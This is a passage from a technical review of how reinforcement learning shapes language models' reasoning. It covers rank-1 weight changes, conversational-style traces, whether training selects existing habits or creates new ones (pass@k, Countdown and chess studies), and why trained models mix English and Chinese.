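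*Sparse but Critical* proposes swapping the shifted tokens to test whether they are responsible for the improvement. In one test, the base model writes, and the experimenters insert the trained model's choices at selected points. In the other, the trained model writes, and they restore the base model's choices. If a few insertions raise the base model's accuracy and a few reversals lower the trained model's, the gains must depend heavily on those points. Consistent with this, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that modifying a small number of tokens was enough to reach accuracy comparable to a fully trained model's.

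Their main finding is about the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. These numbers sit in many large tables, or matrices. For each one, the researchers subtracted the base model's matrix from the trained model's to get the change, ΔW. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits such a change into a sum of simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

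Each part responds to one pattern in the matrix's input (v) and adds one pattern to its output (u), with a strength σ. Researchers call a single part a rank-1 update because it has rank 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero matrix. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the full change consists of about 16.8 million numbers, but the first part needs only 8,193.

Cai and colleagues kept only the first part of the change to each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the base model. Across models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and several reinforcement learning algorithms, the resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. They describe this as recovering over 99% of the gains, which slightly overstates the result because they compared total accuracies, not gains. If training had raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, for example, a model with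 99% of the final accuracy would score 79.2% and recover 96% of the gain, which is still a high share for so small a part of the update.

Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more parts to recover their improvement than models trained by reinforcement learning, and their weights had moved ten to a hundred times as far. This makes sense because imitation, unlike a check on the final answer, sets a target even for tokens that only affect style.

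The first part also changed fairly steadily over training. Cai and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 40% of a run to predict the final model. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the DAPO algorithm, the predicted model raised the average score on six benchmarks from 46.3% to 53.3%, against 53.4% for the complete run. With GRPO, the predicted model scored 49.4%, against 51.5% for the complete run.

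One example suggests that the same rank-1 update changes a model's style as well as its accuracy. Asked for the area of a triangle, the base model began by explaining that "we need to understand the properties of medians and centroids" and got the answer wrong. The fully trained model began, "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me," and correctly answered 8. The model with only the rank-1 update opened with the same words and also answered 8.

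Reinforcement learning may teach more than one simple thing. A rank-1 change in one matrix alters the input to all the later ones, so many such changes can combine to produce complicated effects. Some of the smaller parts also improved reasoning on their own, though by less. Cai and colleagues say that their findings are empirical and lack a rigorous theoretical explanation.

### Traces that resemble conversation

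A trace full of "wait" and "but" can read as though two people were arguing. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning models work partly by simulating an exchange between different points of view, which they call a society of thought. They also mention theories that human thinking is itself an internalised conversation. Dennett's lone questioner belongs with these theories, although they don't discuss his account.

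The first part of their study compared finished models on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other areas. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four behaviours in the traces: asking a question and then answering it, shifting perspective, setting two views in conflict, and reconciling them. Its counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace, the researchers found that an updated version of R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, to show repeated question-and-answer exchanges. The difference for perspective shifts was 21 points. The differences between Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and its ordinary counterpart were larger, at 46 points for question-and-answer exchanges and 38 for perspective shifts.

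These comparisons cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the conversational style. Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on traces that people had helped rewrite in a conversational tone. V3 had its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which may have made its answers more like finished explanations. R1-Zero would have been a better choice because it was not first fine-tuned on such examples, but Kim and colleagues did not include it.

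They also changed a small model's internal activity directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into thousands of features, to find one that responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation. They then strengthened that feature while the model solved Countdown puzzles, which ask for an equation that reaches a target from a few given numbers. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the traces contained more checking, backtracking and conversational behaviour. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features helped much less, but accuracy was still about four percentage points higher than with non-conversational features.

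This seems to conflict with *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, in which traces with a real change of approach were usually less likely to end correctly. But the models wrote those traces without intervention, and they may change approach more often when they are already going wrong. Kim and colleagues likewise found more conversational behaviour on harder problems. Their intervention is better evidence that interruptions can help, at least on puzzles where it makes sense to try another combination. It is weak evidence about where the habit came from, since the small model had learned to reason by imitating R1's text.

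Their controlled training experiment is more informative on that question. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on Countdown for 250 steps using PPO. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and correct format the other 10%, so the model was not rewarded for conversation. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Question-and-answer exchanges increased first, followed by shifts and conflicts of perspective. Shifts in perspective began to decline after about step 160, as the model found answers with fewer of them, and reconciliation hardly increased.

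At training step 40, the model mechanically listed combinations. By step 120, it was writing "Again no luck" and suggesting what "we" could try next. Gemini identified two personas in the later trace, one working by trial and error and the other considering whether the puzzle had a solution. Assigning personas to passages of text is interpretive, although Gemini had done fairly well at telling speakers apart in transcripts of human debates. The increase in questions and disagreements is a more reliable finding because it is based on simpler counts.

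This comes closer to Dennett's story than anything in the R1 comparison. Nobody was listening to the small model, and self-questioning spread because it accompanied correct answers. One important difference is that the model had read an enormous number of other people's conversations, while Dennett's early humans had only their own to draw on. Kim and colleagues call the behaviours spontaneous only in the sense that they were not rewarded directly.

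Researchers also tested whether fine-tuning a model on conversations before reinforcement learning would help. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 500 dialogues in which two to four characters solved puzzles together, and another copy on single-voice solutions to the same puzzles. A larger Qwen model wrote both sets, and all the solutions were correct. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the copy trained on dialogues had an accuracy of about 38%, against 28% for the other. The difference was larger for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen eventually caught up with the copy trained on dialogues.

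Kim and colleagues conclude that conversational structure itself drives the improvement, but their sample texts allow another explanation. In the sample dialogue, the characters reach 20, notice that they need 32, and recalculate. The sample monologue goes directly to the right answer and then verifies it. If the rest of the data is similar, the dialogues gave the model more practice at recovering from failed attempts, which monologues could also include. A fairer comparison would use monologues with as many mistakes and corrections as the dialogues. The researchers also acknowledge that the models were small and the tasks narrow. However, fine-tuning on Countdown dialogues also sped up later training to recognise false political headlines.

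### Rewarding thoughts that predict human text

Reinforcement learning does not have to check final answers. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, describe a method in which the reward comes from existing text. The model sees the beginning of a document and writes a short thought before predicting the next token. The thought earns a reward according to how much it improves that prediction:

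reward = ln *p*(next token | text so far, thought) − ln *p̄*(next token | text so far)

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without writing a thought first. Suppose the text "7 × 12 =" is followed by "84". If the copy gives "84" a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.9 after writing a thought, the reward is ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. A misleading thought that lowers the probability to 0.2 gives a reward of ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92. As in GRPO, the model writes several thoughts at the same point, and training favours those with rewards above the group's average. Training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens in the thought, without adding the ordinary next-token loss.

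The method therefore combines features of both kinds of training. The model has to predict a token that people wrote, but it generates its own thought, and no term in the reward favors thoughts that resemble human reasoning. The method needs no answer key, so developers can use it on ordinary documents. In the experiments, Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied it to only one randomly chosen token per document.

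RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary next-token training on the same documents raised it only to 30.9%. Writing thoughts takes much more computation than predicting tokens directly, so the researchers also gave the ordinary method 35 times as much data to make up the difference, and RLP still scored higher. After identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the RLP model scored 42.5% and the model with extra next-token training scored 39.9%.

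The gain looks larger for a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, whose average score rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. Most of the increase came from science and general knowledge, and scores fell on two of the four mathematics benchmarks. Much of the advantage also disappeared with later training. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the model scored 79% with RLP and 54% without it, but after the same further training the scores were 78% and 74%. Some of the early gain may have come from skills that ordinary later training also teaches, such as how to answer test questions.

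Like next-token training, RLP's reward doesn't depend on whether the text is true. For the homework post with "7 × 12 = 74", the thought that gets the highest reward is one that leads the model to predict 74.

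## Whether reinforcement selects inherited habits or creates new ones

The mathematics of the KL penalty gives an exact form to the idea that reinforcement learning works by selection. Suppose that training could find the policy with the highest possible value of average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. That policy would give each response *y*, with reward *r*(*y*), the probability

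π\*(*y*) = π_base(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best policy because the objective can be rearranged as β ln *Z* − β D_KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π\*.

If the base model gets the pencil problem right in 10% of attempts and β is 0.5, the weight of each correct attempt is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4. Correct attempts then make up 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.90), or about 45% of all attempts. If β is 0.1, they make up more than 99.9%. In both cases, correct attempts keep their frequencies relative to each other, so a conventional solution that was ten times as common as an eccentric one remains so. A response with a probability of zero stays at zero.

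In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) apply the same formula to whole ways of solving a problem, which they call reasoning patterns. They replace the reward with each pattern's success rate and assume that training changes how often a model uses a pattern but not how well the pattern works. In their experiments on arithmetic and competition mathematics, trained models shifted towards patterns with higher success rates. The success rates stayed about the same in some cases, most clearly on an easy version of Countdown, but changed in others.

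The formula cannot show that reinforcement learning is limited to inherited habits in any useful sense, because a language model gives every possible string of tokens at least a tiny probability. DeepSeek's β of 0.001 would multiply the weight of a correct response by exp(1000), a number with 435 digits. In theory, that is enough to turn almost any extremely unlikely response into the usual one, but training can only reward responses the model actually writes.

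### What sampling can reach

R1-Zero wrote 512 attempts in each of 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million in all. If a response pattern had a probability of one in a billion throughout, it would be expected to appear 0.005 times. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 1 in 190. (The pattern here has to be a broad class of responses. Any particular long trace is extremely improbable, even if it is completely ordinary.)

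But each training step changes the model that writes the next attempts, so the probabilities change too. Suppose a method needs three unusual moves, and the base model makes each one independently in one attempt out of 1,000, so all three occur together once in a billion attempts. The first move alone occurs about once every two training steps. If that move on its own raises the chance of a correct answer, training may make it common, say in half of all attempts. The first two moves then occur together about once every four steps. If training makes the second move just as common, all three occur together about once every eight steps.

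This works only if the earlier moves help on their own or on easier problems in the training set. If the method succeeds only when all three moves are present, the first two earn no reward by themselves, so training does not make them more frequent.

Even a rare habit that does help may spread slowly. In the simplified model that Chen and colleagues analyse, a pattern's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its success rate and the model's average accuracy. One of their examples starts with the best pattern at 5%, the second best at 70%, and the others at 25%. Suppose that their success rates are 90%, 80% and 20%. The average accuracy is then 65.5%, so the scores of the top two patterns rise at these rates:

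- best pattern: 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.655) ≈ 0.012
- second-best pattern: 0.70 × (0.80 − 0.655) ≈ 0.102

The second-best pattern initially gains about eight times as fast because the model uses it much more often. Chen and colleagues prove that the model eventually favors the best pattern, but the time this takes can grow faster than exponentially as that pattern's starting probability falls. Their proof uses exact averages over all possible attempts, whereas real training uses samples and could lose a rare pattern altogether. The theory suggests that a model's starting habits should strongly affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning.

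### Four habits and two small models

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this by training two base models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown for 250 steps with PPO. The models had similarly low accuracy at first, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate from around step 30.

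The researchers looked for four habits in the traces:

- **Verification:** checking a result.
- **Backtracking:** dropping an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking a problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the target.

Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. It also showed them more often than the far larger Llama-3.1-70B, in which backtracking was still uncommon, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference.

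To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues primed the models before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning them on a small set of Countdown traces. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces to show particular habits. After priming with traces that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. When the traces contained all four habits, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more common and subgoal setting and backward chaining rarer. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the traces paired it only with backtracking.

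To test whether longer responses helped only by giving the model more computation before its answer, the researchers primed Llama with empty traces and with traces of placeholder tokens as long as the real ones. In both cases, its accuracy after reinforcement learning stayed at about 30% to 35%. Priming with empty traces even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the habits it had started with. By contrast, traces that contained the habits but ended in wrong answers helped Llama just as much as correct ones, so it evidently needed examples of how to search.

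In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues used web mathematics in place of puzzle traces. They examined 200,000 documents from two collections and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent. They then selected documents rich in the four habits, and a larger Qwen model rewrote them as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this material, Llama matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. The same amount of text with few of the habits gave little benefit. The larger Qwen model rewrote both sets, so its general style can't explain the difference, though it may have made the habits more explicit than they were in the original pages.

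These experiments are strong evidence that habits learned by imitation can determine whether a short run of reinforcement learning succeeds. They are weaker evidence that a model must already have the habits, because a different reward can also produce them. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding correct answers alone produced search habits only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only in mathematics. When they also rewarded models for writing more intermediate steps, such habits appeared in every model they tried. In one geometry problem, a Llama model derived a length of zero, noted at step 29 that a rectangle's area cannot be zero, and went back to look for the mistake.

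Ye and colleagues gave the models no examples of backtracking, but they acknowledge that pretraining text already contains some. The reward for length probably gave this rare habit more chances to appear and succeed. If so, Llama's failure on Countdown depended on the reward as well as on what it had learned from text.

### What a model can solve in hundreds of attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more common, the base model should be able to solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models with their reinforcement-trained versions at large values of *k*. For a single problem that a model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

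pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

Consider two problems that a base model solves on 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. Suppose that after training, the model solves the first problem on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50%. Training has made the model more reliable overall but reduced the number of problems it can solve at all.

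Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at *k* = 128. The researchers also followed Qwen2.5-7B through 450 steps of GRPO training on competition problems:

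| Training steps | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The decline on the held-out problems is clear, but the trained model slightly outperformed the base model on MATH500 after 150 steps, even at *k* = 256. All six trained models in a comparison of reinforcement learning algorithms also slightly outperformed the base model on MATH500 at that *k*. The claim that base models consistently do better at large *k* is therefore a little too strong.

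A base model could do well at large *k* by guessing, since many mathematics problems have short answers. To check, Yue and colleagues read the successful traces for the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

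The trained models solved few problems that the base models could not. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In one part of a programming benchmark, a base model could also solve 19 of the 20 problems that its trained version solved.

Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that the base model can already produce all the reasoning paths of the trained model. Part of their evidence comes from perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. They took 16 traces from each model on each of two AIME problems, and found that the trained model's traces had low perplexity under the base model. But averaging can hide a few crucial choices. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.3, and three of them change to tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The perplexity rises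 only from 1.35 to 1.38, although those three choices together have a probability of one in a billion. This is a serious weakness in the test because reinforcement learning seems to shift only a small fraction of a model's token choices.

The same study found that distillation from DeepSeek-R1 raised a small model's results above the base model's at every *k* tested. The small model could therefore learn to do more than it had learned through reinforcement learning.

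### Longer training and combined skills

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training runs were too short. Their step-by-step experiment lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they leave open whether much longer training could overtake the base model. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, cite the 2025 study *ProRL* for the claim that continued reinforcement learning on hard problems can produce new reasoning abilities, but they saw none in their own experiments.

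Other researchers object to pass@k because it counts the problems a model solves but ignores the methods it uses. If a model learned a better method for a problem that the base model already solves occasionally, its pass@k at large *k* would barely change. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of Countdown solutions, treating each part of an expression as a reusable skill. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions first and continued to struggle with ones nested deeply on the right, such as 40 − (30 − (25 − 3)). Park and colleagues argue that pass@k misses this kind of learning.

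A model that learns to combine familiar skills may gain an ability that neither skill provides alone. Yuan and colleagues (2025), as described by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in this way. *Composition-RL* (2026) tests a related idea by joining ordinary problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. On three-part problems, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69% accuracy after training on two-part problems, compared with 40% after training on the original ones. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the averages were 78% and 58%. Joining problems also makes the reward more informative, since a mistake in the first part usually makes the final answer wrong.

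Practising skills separately seems to help less than practising them together. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning produced strong results on individual mathematical skills, but the models usually failed when a problem required combining two of those skills. When problems needed a different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks does improve the separate skills. Most of these results are compatible if models learn to combine skills only when the training problems require it.

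### Experiments with known starting habits

Researchers can't easily tell whether reinforcement learning created a habit if nobody knows everything the base model was trained on. Krishnamurthy and colleagues partly avoided this problem by inventing an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. It works like a clock with 11 hours, so 9 + 4 gives 2, but arbitrary symbols replace the numbers and change from problem to problem. The model must either find the result of several operations on a starting value or work out the starting value from the result.

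The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model on 2,048 solutions with two to five operations. One copy saw only forward solutions, which apply the operations in order. Another saw only backward solutions, which start from the end and undo each operation. A third saw a random mixture, so it had no reason to match the method to the problem. All three then had reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. Their accuracy on problems of that length was:

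| Solutions in fine-tuning | Find the result: before → after | Find the start: before → after | Overall: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods learned to use the forward one to find results and the backward one to find starting values, mostly within about 40 steps. The other two never learned the method they had not seen. When the researchers made finding a result the task in 90% of the training problems, about 90% of the model's solutions came to use the forward method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking could spread in larger models for a similar reason, with training favouring the habit because it earns reward on the training problems.

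However, the backward-only model also became much better at its one method, which contradicts the assumption that success rates stay fixed. If mistakes at each operation are independent, a rise from 39% to 96% on problems of this length corresponds to getting each operation right about 99.5% of the time instead of 88%. The model was already likely to get each operation right, so the improvement didn't require anything new. It did require harder practice problems, since reinforcement learning on problems with only two to five operations didn't improve either single-method model on the longer ones.

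Another experiment tested chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Models that had seen two-part chains in fine-tuning learned to solve chains of three to five parts. Models that had seen only separate problems didn't improve, even though they had the skills for each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because the small model in this experiment so rarely completed a chain that it had almost no successes to learn from.

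Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, had more control over the starting data because they trained their models from scratch on chess. The models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. The researchers then fine-tuned them on puzzle solutions and on reasoning traces made of possible continuations from a pretrained chess model. The traces contained chess moves but no ordinary language. During reinforcement learning, a model earned a reward only if it played every move of a puzzle's solution correctly.

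In chess, the researchers could also estimate the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. The formula for the best policy does not predict this second effect, because a wrong move earns no reward and should become less likely relative to any correct one. A likely cause is that what the model learned from other puzzles generalised badly to positions where it rarely found the solution.

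These opposite effects may explain why single-attempt accuracy rose steadily while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models. Shen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen the model's existing preferences. Their data support this well if sharpening means exaggerating every preference by the same amount, because that pattern fitted only moderately well. But a move with a probability just under 5% isn't very rare, since many chess positions have about 30 legal moves and a player choosing at random would pick each one about 3% of the time. Training could easily have sampled many of these moves from the start.

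The chess models still depended heavily on what they had learned from human games. A model's loss at the end of pretraining almost perfectly predicted its accuracy rank after reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more data also tended to improve faster during reinforcement learning. In that stage, the models came to consider more alternatives at each point but didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

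### When a habit counts as new

Some of these disagreements are factual. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that it didn't unless the model had already seen examples. Researchers could settle this by running both kinds of training on the same model and varying its initial success rate. To settle whether very long training raises pass@k above the base model's, they could continue the runs and give both models the same large number of attempts.

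Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts and the trained model solves it nine times in ten. Yue and colleagues would call this an old ability that has become more reliable. Someone who gets only one attempt could reasonably call it a new ability. Shen and colleagues call it "discovery" when moves rise from below 5%, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a far larger gain in accuracy as improving an existing strategy.

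A behaviour is more usefully classed as new if the base model probably would not have produced it in as many attempts as training used. Asking whether the base model could possibly produce it is too strict a test, because the answer is always yes. For a run as long as R1-Zero's, the threshold is roughly one in five million. Most of the gains in these experiments involve behaviour far more common than that, so they count as selection. However, if training made several moves common one at a time, a long combination of them could fall well below the threshold and count as new, even if people had written down every individual move.

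Whether a habit counts as new depends on how broadly it is described. If a proof uses only familiar lemmas but in an order nobody has tried, the use of each lemma is an old habit, while the whole argument is new. Mathematicians would normally call such a proof new, and by the same standard, reinforcement learning would create some new methods from inherited parts.

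## Why reinforcement-trained models mix languages

R1-Zero's traces sometimes switch between English and Chinese partway through a problem, although nothing in its training required this. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the switching to the base model, whose pretraining data was mostly in those two languages, but elsewhere says only that the data "might be the cause".

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. In one, the model is converting a point to polar coordinates in Chinese, reaches a division by zero, and ends the sentence with the English word "undefined". That word takes one token, while each of the two usual Chinese equivalents takes two, and one of them can also mean "meaningless". The model also uses English for technical names, such as "Pythagorean identity",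 and for stock phrases like "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". On harder problems it sometimes switches entirely to English after getting stuck, though it often still fails. Most switches are brief, and with Chinese questions only about 4% of the model's tokens were in the other language.

### How mixing spreads without a reward of its own

GRPO can make mixing more common even though no reward mentions language. Consider again the group of 16 attempts in which 4 are correct, so that each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose that six of the attempts mix languages and three of those are correct, while only one of the ten single-language attempts is. The average advantages are then:

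- mixed: (3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58) / 6 ≈ +0.58
- single-language: (1 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58) / 10 ≈ −0.35

Every token in an attempt shares its advantage, including those where the language changes, so the model will mix more often in later attempts.

This calculation requires only that mixed attempts are correct more often, whether or not mixing is the cause. For example, if a model has mainly learned to recheck its work in English, a Chinese trace that stops to recheck will also tend to switch to English. When rechecking leads to a correct answer, training reinforces the switch too. If mixed and single-language attempts were equally accurate, both averages would be zero, and the amount of mixing would change only by chance.

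Li and colleagues looked for this process in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and other researchers had then trained further with GRPO. They tested saved versions of the model on English mathematics problems:

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, single-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
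| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher, as the explanation requires. At step 1,200 they scored lower, yet mixing still rose to 100%. This reversal may be noise. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, and if there were only 64 responses, just nine at that step were in a single language. Once every attempt mixes languages, as in the final row, GRPO has no single-language attempts to compare them with, so it cannot discourage mixing even if mixing has become harmful.

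The same researchers compared models at different stages of training on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, in English and Chinese. English questions almost never led to a switch. With Chinese questions, the results were:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 |
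| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes reinforcement on checkable answers | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | Includes reinforcement on checkable answers | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement on checkable answers only | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| R1 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement, with a reward for consistent language | 27.1% | 4.39 |

The four Alibaba models fit the claim that reinforcement on checkable answers triggers mixing. Fine-tuning and human feedback, which favour responses people find readable, reduced it, and the two reasoning models mixed more than the base model. The DeepSeek models fit less well. R1-Zero, the only model in the table whose later training consisted entirely of reinforcement learning, switched languages on barely more problems than V3 and on fewer than R1. (DeepSeek's base model switched on 32.2% of problems, but Li and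 colleagues set that figure aside because the model often rambled.) They suggest that R1-Zero's figure may be low because they always took the most probable next token, which would hide switches that appear only when tokens are picked partly at random. They call their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary because most of the models also went through other kinds of training.

### Whether mixing improves the reasoning

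If mixing helps a model reason, preventing it should lower accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking every English token in its responses to Chinese questions while allowing mathematical notation. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 90.6% to 85.0%. But blocking English raised accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance examination. The researchers think such questions appear mostly in Chinese in the model's training data, so it reasons about them better in Chinese but switches to English anyway.

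The drop on MATH500 doesn't prove that the English words were useful. When the software blocks a word the model was about to write, the model has to continue from wording it would rarely have chosen, which could cause mistakes in any language. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint itself may lower performance.

They also tested individual switches, both natural and forced, by comparing complete solutions with and without a change of language at one position. In 2,670 such comparisons on Gaokao questions, the switch turned a wrong answer into a right one in 382 cases (14%) and a right answer into a wrong one in 268 (10%). In the other 76%, it didn't affect whether the answer was correct. Changing any word in a long trace can alter what follows, so some of the helpful and harmful cases are probably accidents. But the effects were partly predictable. When a small network trained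 on the model's internal activity was used to choose which switches to allow or force, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions. This is reasonable evidence that some switches help, and also evidence that most are harmless and that the model had not learned to use them especially well.

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, studied which kinds of language mixing are useful. They first collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models, with questions in 18 languages, and later generated more than 80,000 from models they had fine-tuned. Traces were more likely to end in a correct answer if English dominated, if the languages were more evenly balanced, and if the words had the right meaning for their context. Frequent switching back and forth was correlated with wrong answers in the larger collection, but not significantly in the first.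 In the first collection, smoother mixed text was correlated with worse performance. These are only correlations, and another language model rated the traces for accuracy and smoothness, but the results suggest that finding a correct term matters more than switching itself.

Using several languages may also help during training by making a model's attempts at a question more varied. GRPO learns from differences between attempts, so the model may learn more when they vary more. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, had a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters write five responses to each mathematics question, one in a language of its choice and four in randomly assigned languages. After training, it averaged 70.6% on four benchmarks in English, compared with 66.8% for a copy trained with GRPO on English responses alone. For a Llama model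 with 8 billion parameters, the scores were 48.6% and 46.9%. However, the instructions varied the language between responses, so the gains provide little evidence about switching languages in the middle of a trace.

### The pull of the pretraining languages

DeepSeek suggests a third possible explanation, after usefulness and the lack of any penalty. A model may switch towards the languages that dominate its training data because it reasons better in them, or just because it has seen more of them. This fits Li and colleagues' results, where switches were common with Chinese questions and almost absent with English ones.

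In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models logic puzzles in six languages and school and university questions in 15. The models mixed languages most often when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and they tended to mix in one or both of those. The final answers usually stayed in the language of the question.

To measure mixing, the researchers identified the language of each line of a trace and calculated the entropy of those labels, which is zero for a single language and rises as the lines are split more evenly among several. The logic puzzles ask which characters tell the truth and which lie, and each added character makes a puzzle harder. Entropy mostly rose with the number of characters. In a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, it also rose from 0.11 for elementary mathematics to 0.32 for high-school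 and 0.39 for college mathematics. Science and mathematics had higher entropy than the humanities even where accuracy was similar. Part of that difference could be measurement error, because software has trouble identifying the language of lines that are mostly symbols.

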